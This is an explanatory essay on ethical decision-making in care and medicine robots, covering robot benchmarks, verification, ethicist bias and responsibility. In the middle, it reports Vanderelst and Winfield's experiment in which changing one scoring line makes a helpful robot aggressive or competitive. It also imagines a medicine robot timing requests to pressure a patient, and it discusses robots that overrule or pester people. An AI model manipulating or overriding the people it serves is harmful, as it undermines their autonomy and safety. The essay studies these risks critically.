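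A change of body can also break a model. In a simulated task, *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) trained models on 1,000 demonstrations with one industrial arm, then switched to another manufacturer's arm and moved its base. Models that expressed their movements in the usual ways failed completely, while a model that took the arm's geometry into account kept a high success rate. After 50 demonstrations with the new arm, models that specified where the hand should go caught up, but models that specified the angle of each joint did worst. This makes sense, since turning an elbow by 20 degrees moves the hand further on a long arm than on a short one.

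*LAP* (2026) trained a model to describe movements in ordinary language and tested it on real robots it had never controlled. It roughly doubled the performance of earlier models, a gain of about 30 percentage points. If both figures refer to the same average, performance rose from about 30 to 60 per cent, which is impressive on an unfamiliar robot but would be alarmingly low for one that hands out medicine. *Cloak* (2026) objects that the grippers in that experiment all looked much alike. It argues that the appearance of the robot's own hand is the decisive obstacle, and so hides the hand from the model. A hospital that fitted its robots with a different gripper might therefore change their behaviour without changing their software.

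The published results for Gemini Robotics 2, as Innovation Post gives them, also vary widely:

| Body | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Picking objects off a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking objects off a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking objects off the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Franka Duo with a gripper | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
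| | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

These are Google DeepMind's own figures, and the tasks differ too much to rank the robots' bodies. But the figures are relevant to the example of the penicillin tablet, which a robot should remove before an allergic neighbour finds it. Two robots could both conclude that they should pick up the tablet, but the one whose patient dropped it on the floor would be more likely to fail.

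Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a smaller model in the same family can adapt to a new body within hours, using fewer than 200 examples. Two hospitals that supplied their own examples would therefore end up with slightly different models under the same name.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra coordinating a robot's base, torso and arms to throw away rubbish, take a cup from a cabinet, and open a door and go through it. Additional written guidance changed how the model grasped objects and improved its success. The descriptions of individual runs show that the model can do these tasks, but not how reliably.

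None of these results concerns an ethical choice, and the closest tests deal with physical safety. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) asks models some questions that apply to any machine and others that depend on the body they are told they have. In one example, based on a real injury report, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model must identify the danger and judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce it.

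*ARC* also concludes from that work that no model in the study reasoned well enough about the limits of a specific body, and that smaller models running on the robot itself scored lower than large ones running in data centres. A care home with a poor internet connection might therefore get a less safe robot, even with the same written constitution. Dutchcowboys describes a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Those abilities are closer to what a medicine robot needs, but a robot that refuses every unsafe lift could still pester a patient who has already made her decision.

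Researchers could test this directly by putting the same ethical rule into several different robots and having actors follow the same script to refuse medicine from each. Comparing the robots' scores and actions would show how much of their ethical behaviour came from the code.

### The same robot with one line changed

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) kept the robot's body and nearly all its code the same, but changed how the program scored outcomes.

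The experiment used two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One stood in for a human and the other was her assistant. The floor had two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. Only the assistant had information about which was which. About once a second, its program evaluated five options: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button. For each option, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the human would go wherever the assistant pointed.

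The program then calculated how good each outcome was for each robot:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

Here $d$ is the robot's final distance in metres from the wrong button. The human's $q$ is about 0.08 if she ends up on the wrong button and almost 1 if she ends up a metre away from it.

The helpful version of the assistant chose the option with the highest $q$ for the human. The competitive version used its own $q$ instead. The aggressive version used the human's $q$ with a minus sign in front, so it preferred whatever was worst for her. Assuming that the buttons are a metre apart, the values come out as follows:

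| The human is heading for | Her $q$ if the assistant does nothing | Her $q$ if it points to the other button | Helpful assistant | Aggressive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 | Points | Does nothing |
| The right button | 1.00 | 0.08 | Does nothing | Points |

The real robots behaved this way. The helpful assistant stepped in only when the human was making a mistake, and the aggressive one stepped in only when she wasn't. The competitive assistant walked to the right button itself whatever she did, and blocked her path if she was going there too. Vanderelst and Winfield show only three repetitions of each situation, but they claim only that the change is possible, and three are enough to show that.

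A robot needs to predict people's behaviour to help them, and it can use the same predictions to exploit them. Suppose a medicine robot has learned that a patient rarely refuses her medicine in front of her daughter. If it is programmed to respect the patient's own decision, it could ask her when she is alone, but if it is programmed to increase the number of doses taken, it could wait for the daughter. A manager with no malicious intent might request a switch from the first goal to the second to improve adherence figures.

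Vanderelst and Winfield are more worried about hackers and users who change the settings. They conclude that this risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Two years earlier, in a draft with the same title, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation governed their use. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and suggested that a robot should have to check its ethical rules with a secure server before using them.

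If that check fails, the whole robot shuts down in the draft, so the patient gets no medicine from it, but in the published version the robot carries on without its ethical rules, perhaps much like the engineer's timer. A medicine robot should probably stop and alert a nurse, since staff can bring a tablet themselves but can't easily undo the effects of pestering a patient all night.

### Limiting what any of the robots can do

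Designers can rule out the worst behaviour of a robot with an ethical code without predicting everything else it will do. Robots A and B differ on whether to ask again, but neither will force the tablet on the patient, because MedEthEx's list of options doesn't include force. Even the aggressive Nao could only walk, point or stand still.

Designers can narrow the difference further by limiting requests. If no robot may ask more than twice before calling a nurse, the patient hears only one unnecessary question because of robot B's mistake. Designers could also have a robot call the nurse whenever its reading of a refusal is uncertain. This creates a new threshold, between certain and uncertain, but misjudging it is a less serious mistake.

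A limit helps only if the program obeys it in every situation. Formal verification is a way to check this. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker for their proof about the rescue on a grid. A model checker is software that searches all of a program's possible runs for one that breaks a stated property.

They also tested the consequence engine by itself, without a grid, a robot or a hole. The checker gave the engine four unnamed actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 65,536 possible situations. In all of them, the engine chose an action that would put the human in the hole only when all four actions would.

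This second proof is more useful for a care home with eleven robots because it doesn't depend on the robot's body. Any robot that runs the same engine as written gets the same guarantee. However, the guarantee takes the predicted outcomes as given. MedEthEx's rule is similarly guaranteed to accept any refusal that scores as fully autonomous. This holds for both robot A and robot B, but robot B still asks its patient again because the error happened before the rule received the score.

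The grid model also shows that a result proved for a model may not hold for a physical robot. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in their model one human never fell into the hole and the other fell about 72 per cent of the time, so the robot always saved somebody. Winfield's physical robot often saved nobody. The simulated robot could reach any square in a single step, whereas the real one needed time to turn and drive. The simulated robot also began by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which usually left the hole between it and the same human. Which human was in danger therefore depended on how the robot chose among equally good squares, and Dennis and colleagues note that a random choice would have changed the result.

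The program was rewritten in another language for the checker. The rewritten version ranked humans strictly above robots, whereas the original added up weighted scores. The proof therefore applies to the rewritten version, but not automatically to the original, which drove the e-puck robots.

Some limits would remain even if the model matched the robot perfectly. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't avoid an action that leaves only bad options afterwards. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. Dennis and colleagues expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, where a person's privacy often competes with the need to report something, such as a refusal to take medicine.

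### Testing each robot

Testing covers what the proof leaves out, including whether this particular robot's microphone picks up a quiet "no" and whether its brakes work on this particular floor. But unlike a proof, which covers every case in a simplified world, testing covers only a few real cases. If a robot handles 60 staged refusals without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, because a robot with that error rate would pass the test about one time in 20.

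Simulation can reduce the amount of real-world testing. More than 90 per cent of the test runs during the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5 took place in a simulator, though the researchers say that real tests are still necessary to judge a model's quality. *ARC* similarly says that a model's good score on a safety benchmark doesn't certify what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

It would make sense for the care home to prove the shared limits once, such as the cap on requests, and then test every robot on its own ward. Staff could act out the same refusals in front of each robot, including a whispered refusal, a shaken head and a sleepy "maybe later". They should compare the robots' scores as well as their actions, because two robots that both leave the room may have scored the patient differently and would then act differently when the medicine is more important. The home should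 repeat the tests whenever someone replaces a camera, fits a new gripper or updates the model, even if the ethical code has not changed.

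## Medical-ethics expertise, and who answers for the robot's choices

Staged refusals can reveal whether a robot behaves as its designers intended, but someone still has to decide how it ought to behave. Designers make that judgement piece by piece, through decisions that look technical:

- which duties the robot considers
- how many levels each duty has, and what the levels mean
- whose verdicts the program learns from
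- when the robot must hand over to a person
- what counts as a pass in testing

In the code, these five ethical judgements appear as a list of variables, a range of numbers, a data file, a threshold and a percentage. An engineer can make all five without noticing that any of them is ethical.

MedEthEx and METHAD both omit the duty of justice, so neither can take into account the patient a nurse leaves in order to answer the robot's call.

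The levels used to score duties matter as much as the duties themselves. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson describe a rule for medication reminders that scores harm and autonomy only from −1 to 1, a coarser scale than MedEthEx's. The robot notifies the overseer whenever notifying scores at least one point better on harm, whatever the autonomy scores are. A probable headache and a probable stroke can therefore both count as one point of harm, and a man's decades-long religious refusal can score the same as a sleepy "no". This may be acceptable, since telling a nurse is a much milder step than giving the drug. But no patient can prevent the report by having better reasons, and whoever chose the range helped decide that.

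Deciding when the robot should hand over to a nurse involves a similar choice. In the collection *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), Mark Waser argues that medical machines need a way to recognise situations beyond their competence. A robot that hands over more readily exposes patients to fewer of its mistakes but makes more needless calls. How many needless calls are worth accepting to prevent one mistake depends on how bad the mistake would be and what else the nurse could be doing.

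The Andersons propose an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, as the pass mark. The machine passes if a significant number of its choices match an ethicist's, as GenEth's did. Van Rysewyk and Pontier compared a different program with medical professionals instead of ethicists, and its choices matched theirs in six simulated cases.

Counting how often a robot agrees with the ethicists gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two robots each agree with them on 90 of 100 refusals. The first robot's ten mistakes are all unnecessary calls to a nurse, while the second robot wrongly leaves ten confused patients without an essential drug. Both score 90 per cent, but a care home should not treat them as equally safe.

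### What each person knows about a refused tablet

Nobody has all the knowledge these decisions require. Suppose a woman in a care home refuses a tablet at eight in the evening.

| Person | What this person may know | What the robot may do without that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | A late dose of some Parkinson's drugs can leave a patient unable to move, while a late cholesterol tablet rarely matters | Respond to every late dose in the same way |
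| Nurse | This patient says "later" when she means "no" | Record a postponement and keep coming back |
| Ethicist | Correcting a false belief helps a patient decide, whereas repeating a request may only wear her down | Score both as pressure |
| Engineer | The microphone often misses speech when the television is on | Ask again after she has already answered |
| Patient | The tablet makes her dizzy and she nearly fell on Tuesday, but she hasn't told anyone | Report a refusal without its reason |

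The patient's knowledge is the easiest to miss because she probably won't be at the design meetings. In *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner (2022) recommend involving a wider range of people, including people with disabilities, directly and consistently in decisions about social robots. Hutler and colleagues make a similar case for involving professionals whose work a robot will share, such as nurses and surgical assistants.

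Designers may not learn enough about good care by asking a nurse what she knows. In van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that good care depends on know-how, the skill with which carers engage with patients. A nurse may recognise that a patient's "later" means "no" without being able to explain how. Designers would have to watch her medicine rounds, and even then they might record what was said but miss the patient's glance at the door, from which she knew he wanted her to leave.

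### Whether ethicists have expertise to offer

The ethicist's place in the table is the most controversial, because a pharmacist can check a claim about a drug against trials, but an ethicist can't use a trial to establish that respecting a patient's refusal was right.

The Andersons answer that ethicists agree more than people think. Hard cases get attention, as disasters do in the news, while nobody writes about the settled ones. Where ethicists can't agree, the Andersons think it would be unwise to let machines operate at all. Tatjana Kochetkova, another contributor to *Machine Medical Ethics*, would limit medical machines to "consensus cases" that professional codes of conduct already cover. An advantage of this limit is that a code usually reflects the views of more people than a research team's panel does.

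People can agree on a case without agreeing on ethical theory. In the same collection, Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas challenge the Andersons' use of prima facie duties and propose a form of utilitarianism instead, but their theory gives the same verdict in the medical case that the Andersons studied. A robot's designers could use that verdict without deciding who is right about duties, although the two theories may give different verdicts for another patient.

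More worryingly, ethicists' verdicts may depend on things that shouldn't matter. Experiments had already found this in people without philosophical training. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the usual reply, known as the expertise defence, that results from laypeople may not apply to trained philosophers.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested that reply. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. They followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

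Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, somebody flips a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping a person into it through a trapdoor. Half the participants were told to reflect, consider other versions of the case and wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

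Among the professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent gave both cases the same moral rating when the switch case came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 per cent, but the comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no level of expertise that reduced the effect of order, and neither reflection nor a previously stable opinion reduced it.

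The wording of the options affected choices even more. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. When the options described how many would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when the same options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

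These results are a problem for any program that learns from verdicts. Suppose three ethicists read about a man dying for his religious beliefs just before they judge a milder refusal of treatment. The first case could push all three in the same direction, and the designers would mistake a shared bias for a consensus. An ethicist might also enter a higher harm score after reading "one patient in four will need hospital treatment" than after reading "three in four will stay well".

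The evidence has limits, though. Clinical ethicists discussing a real patient can ask questions, hear other views and learn what happened afterwards, and the experiments tested none of this. Some judgements were also fairly steady. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for pushing the hiker was 5.5 when participants saw that case first and 5.2 when they saw it second, while the rating for the switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2. The 2012 study also found that the order of cases changed how many philosophers endorsed a general principle about harming people as a means, but the later study did not find this effect.

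Designers can guard against much of this with little effort. They could give each ethicist the cases in a different order, describe every risk both ways, and repeat some of the cases a month later. The program would then learn only from verdicts that stayed the same. If few did, that would be a good reason to leave such cases to people.

Ethicists may also be more useful for their arguments than for their verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on problems with a tempting wrong answer, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups. An ethicist with those skills might ask why MedEthEx counts correcting a false rumour as a violation of autonomy. The team could assess her argument for itself, which it couldn't do if she gave only a verdict.

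### Ethicists, surveys and votes

Designers could ask the public instead. In Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), the roboticist AJung Moon describes a mail-delivery robot that needs the same lift as a person. She and her colleagues asked eight people about 12 versions of this situation, which varied in whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift or waiting for it, and whether the person was in a wheelchair, carrying something heavy or empty-handed. Respondents ranked four options for the robot: giving way, doing nothing, asking the person to get out, or explaining the errand and asking whether the person was in a hurry.

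People preferred the conversation in every version when the mail was urgent, but always wanted the robot to give way when the mail was ordinary. The team then trained a PR2 robot by trial and error, rewarding it for the response people ranked highest and penalising it for the one they ranked lowest.

Eight people are far too few to represent the public, and Moon presents this as a pilot study. It still shows an advantage of asking people, because they favoured a response that avoids deciding in advance whose errand matters more. A medicine robot could likewise ask, "Is this a bad time?" before weighing anything. But a survey counts everyone's preference equally, so the views of people who can take the stairs may outweigh those of the few who can't.

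Borenstein and colleagues surveyed laypeople and ethics experts about whether deception is acceptable when teaching an older adult to sort pills into an organiser. Their questions described one human helping another, and they planned to use the answers as a foundation for programming robots. They also ask whether robots and people should have to behave the same way. A woman might forgive her grandson for saying she had sorted the pills perfectly when she hadn't, but feel differently about a company that had programmed thousands of robots to say it.

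Hutler and colleagues think some trade-offs are not for ethicists or survey respondents to decide. Their example is facial recognition, which can conflict with privacy. A medicine robot that recognises faces is less likely to give a tablet to the wrong person, but it may record everyone who visits. They compare such choices to public health policy, where several options may be morally permissible and society has to choose one through its democratic institutions.

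This is convincing for rules that affect everyone in the building. A visitor hasn't agreed to the robot's camera, and an ethicist has no authority to agree for him. It helps less with the details of care, because no parliament will decide how long a robot should wait before asking again. Residents could reasonably settle that themselves, within limits the law sets for everyone.

### How expertise gets into a design

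An ethicist can review a finished robot or join the team that builds it, an approach known as embedded ethics. The main advantage of joining the team is that she can raise problems early. For example, she could object that the program's autonomy scale is too coarse before the team collects hundreds of verdicts using it, while someone who reviews only the finished program could object only afterward. But she may also become friends with the engineers and depend on the company for her salary, so she needs a way to report serious concerns to someone outside the company.

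Hospitals already employ or consult clinical ethicists, and a program that turns 20 answers into a score does only a small part of their job. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities lists interpersonal skills and the ability to run a consultation as core competencies, alongside ethical analysis. When a daughter and a doctor disagree about a refusal of treatment, the consultant may spend most of her time finding out what each of them fears.

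The tools that researchers discuss for clinical ethics often do something different again. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review of the reasons for and against such support, lists five:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| METHAD | Scores a treatment using principles of medical ethics |
| Patient Preference Predictor | Estimates what a patient who can't decide would want, from her characteristics and data on other people's preferences |
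| Resuscitation algorithm | Predicts whether a patient would want resuscitation in an emergency |
| Autonomy algorithm | Predicts an incapacitated patient's preferences from health records and social media |
| Surgery algorithm | Assesses the risks of major surgery, with the aim of reducing bias in choosing patients |

Three of the five predict what a particular patient would want, rather than addressing ethics in general. Such a prediction might help staff when a patient with advanced dementia refuses a tablet and has no relatives. But it would be dangerous if a robot second-guessed a competent patient's refusal because people like her usually accept, when she can answer for herself.

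Official standards cover only part of the problem. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, deals mainly with physical hazards, so a robot that meets it could still pester a patient. Under the British standard BS 8611, designers should assess ethical hazards such as deception and loss of trust. Borenstein and colleagues cite IEEE 7010-2020, an engineering association's recommended practice for assessing how autonomous systems affect human well-being. None of these standards can provide a number for how much harm should outweigh a particular woman's refusal.

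Medical guidance can also overlook patients. Tamir points out that the American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for openness about AI towards both doctors and patients, but their details on what to disclose cover only doctors. Tamir argues that patients also need an explanation of what the robot does, how independent it is and what the alternatives are, so that they can consent to its care. For example, a patient needs to know that the robot reports refusals before she can decide whether she wants a nurse to bring her tablets instead.

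Nursing staff also need a say for practical reasons. A review that Tamir cites found that they wanted ultimate control over care robots and worried that nursing courses didn't teach them how to use the technology. Tamir also cites James Wright's study of a Japanese nursing home, where the robots didn't save labour and staff spent time on them that they had previously spent with residents. Designers who assume a nurse is always free to take over may therefore be relying on time that the nurse now spends on the robot. In *Machine Medical Ethics*, Blay Whitby draws a lesson from aviation, where professionals accept new technology only if they take a full part in changing procedures at every stage.

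### The Partnership Principle

A nurse who sends a robot to a bedside has her own duties to the patient. Hutler and colleagues propose the Partnership Principle, which forbids a person to work with an independent robot on a task unless she knows, or reasonably believes, that the robot will do it without violating her moral, professional or legal obligations. For example, if a nurse may not hide a tablet in a competent patient's yoghurt, she also may not send a robot that will hide it.

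Their practical reason for the principle is that partners with different rules misunderstand each other. They borrow an example from Kant, in which a servant tells a murderer at the door that the owner of the house is out. The owner, not expecting the lie, slips out the back door and runs into the murderer. On a ward, a nurse might assume the robot reports every refusal when it reports only the third. She would then take its silence to mean the patient had swallowed the tablet.

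The moral reason is that people shouldn't escape a duty by delegating the task to someone or something that doesn't share it. A manager might never order a nurse to ask a frail patient ten times, because the nurse would object. A manager who buys a robot that asks ten times gets the same result without the objection.

Hutler and colleagues accept that the principle may not apply when a robot can't do much harm. If Atticus's robot vacuum cleaner bumps into Betty's toe, he arguably hasn't broken his duty not to kick her. But if his driverless car runs over her foot, he can't excuse himself by saying its makers programmed it with different principles. A medicine robot could do as much harm as the car, though a robot that only delivers clean towels probably couldn't.

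The difficult part of the principle is "reasonably believes". A nurse can't read the robot's code and may have had no choice about using it. Her belief has to rest on the manufacturer's evidence and the care home's tests, so the principle should also apply to the people who buy the robot and put it on her ward. If they can't tell her how it handles a refusal, they shouldn't ask her to rely on it.

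The principle is also only a minimum, because a robot may need stricter rules than the nurse it works with, for example about challenging a patient's decision. Hutler and colleagues would have trained staff handle any task with ethical complexities beyond the robot's abilities.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose the robot accepts a patient's refusal of a drug that prevents blood clots, and she has a stroke two days later. Her family wants to know who is responsible.

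In *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* (2015), Anderson and Anderson argue that a robot with ethical principles is an ethical agent, but that its human designers should be held responsible for what it does. Tamir extends responsibility to the people who deploy the robot, and describes care by robot as a triangle of patient, robot and human carer. Tamir also cites Floridi's view that calling a machine a moral agent doesn't relieve its creator of responsibility.

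That seems right as far as it goes, but "the designers and deployers" could be hundreds of people. Which of them should answer for the stroke depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The robot misheard a question as a refusal, and the manufacturer had never tested it in a noisy room | The manufacturer |
| The program followed a verdict that ignored misinformation | The team that chose and approved the verdict |
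| The doctor entered too low a figure for the harm of a missed dose | The doctor |
| The robot called for help, but one nurse was looking after 60 residents | The managers |
| The patient understood the risk and refused | Nobody, because the decision was hers |

The family can find out which of these happened only if someone kept the right records. Waser argues in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection that documenting how a medical machine reaches its decisions will matter more than the individual decisions. In the stroke case, the record should include the sound the robot picked up, the scores it calculated, the rule it applied and the name of the person who approved that rule.

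Some philosophers worry that nobody would be to blame for a robot's mistake, even if the records were perfect. Hutler and colleagues cite Andreas Matthias, who called this a responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. If a robot learned its behaviour from millions of examples, its makers may not have been able to foresee this particular mistake. The nurse was elsewhere, and the robot isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

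The gap in responsibility is narrower than it first appears. The makers may not have foreseen that the robot would misunderstand this patient on this evening, but they knew that such robots sometimes misunderstand people. Someone who releases a dog in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still responsible for releasing it. A manufacturer that sells a robot knowing its error rate, and a care home that accepts that rate, have both made a decision they can answer for.

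A gap in responsibility can remain when everyone took reasonable care. The law can still require the manufacturer or the care home to compensate the patient, since compensation doesn't always depend on fault. But the patient may want more than money. Hutler and colleagues observe that when one person is responsible for harming another, they usually have a duty to apologise and repair the harm. Before the robot's first round, a care home could at least name one person with the authority to stop it, who would also meet the family and explain what happened if it caused harm.

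The opposite danger is that the nearest human takes all the blame. If the robot sends a nurse 40 alerts in a shift and she misses the important one, the log will show that the robot alerted her and she didn't respond. Whoever set the threshold for those alerts should be held responsible before she is.

### The case for leaving ethics out

If responsibility stays with people, it may be simpler to leave the ethical decisions with them too. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason about ethics. They would halt the sale of robots advertised as having this ability, but let academics keep studying it.

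Machine ethicists often say such robots are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals and care homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. For example, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports them to the operator, who decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

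They also doubt that a robot should stop people from misusing it. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. A rule that is usually right could trap her. This is a good argument against robots that overrule people, though it has less force against a medicine robot whose strongest response is to call a nurse.

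They also reject the claim that machines could reason better than people. Establishing that would require a standard of moral truth to measure both against, and philosophers dispute whether one exists and whether anyone could know it. A medicine robot does not need such a standard, because people who disagree about moral truth can still agree that nobody should force a tablet on a competent adult, and can check whether a robot ever does.

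Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see a contradiction in promoting these robots as a response to unpredictable behaviour while asking the public to trust them. The criticism is fair for a robot whose makers can't predict what it will do, but it applies less well to one with firm limits. A patient can trust such a robot never to ask more than twice, even if the patient doesn't know exactly when it will ask.

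Their proposed ban covers only robots said to reason about ethics, so the engineer's robot with the timer could stay on sale, even though its settings also reflect ethical choices. A better rule would require every manufacturer to state what its robot does when a patient refuses, and why.

The warning about skills is harder to answer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. If the robot deals with all the easy refusals, nurses will meet only the difficult ones, without the practice the easy ones gave them. A home could have nurses do some of the medicine rounds, but the robot would then save them less time.

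Borenstein and colleagues think it may be justifiable to program robots to follow formal laws and professional codes, but they see too many problems, technical and otherwise, to release a robot that tries to reason about ethics as a human does. Under this approach, a medicine robot could have a fixed limit on how many requests it makes, be barred from using deception or force, and have to call the nurse after any refusal.

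In a staffed care home, a robot that calls a nurse at every refusal may well be enough. If 60 residents each receive medicine three times a day and refuse one dose in 20 (both figures are invented), the robot would call a nurse nine times a day. A nurse could probably manage that, and she would judge each refusal better than any program described so far, so the home would gain little from a robot that weighed the duties itself.

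The argument is weaker for a woman who lives alone with a robot and wants to stay there. If she refuses her medication at three in the morning and nobody answers the robot's call, the robot has to wait, ask her again or send for an ambulance. Its makers will have chosen one of these in advance, whether or not they asked her which she preferred.
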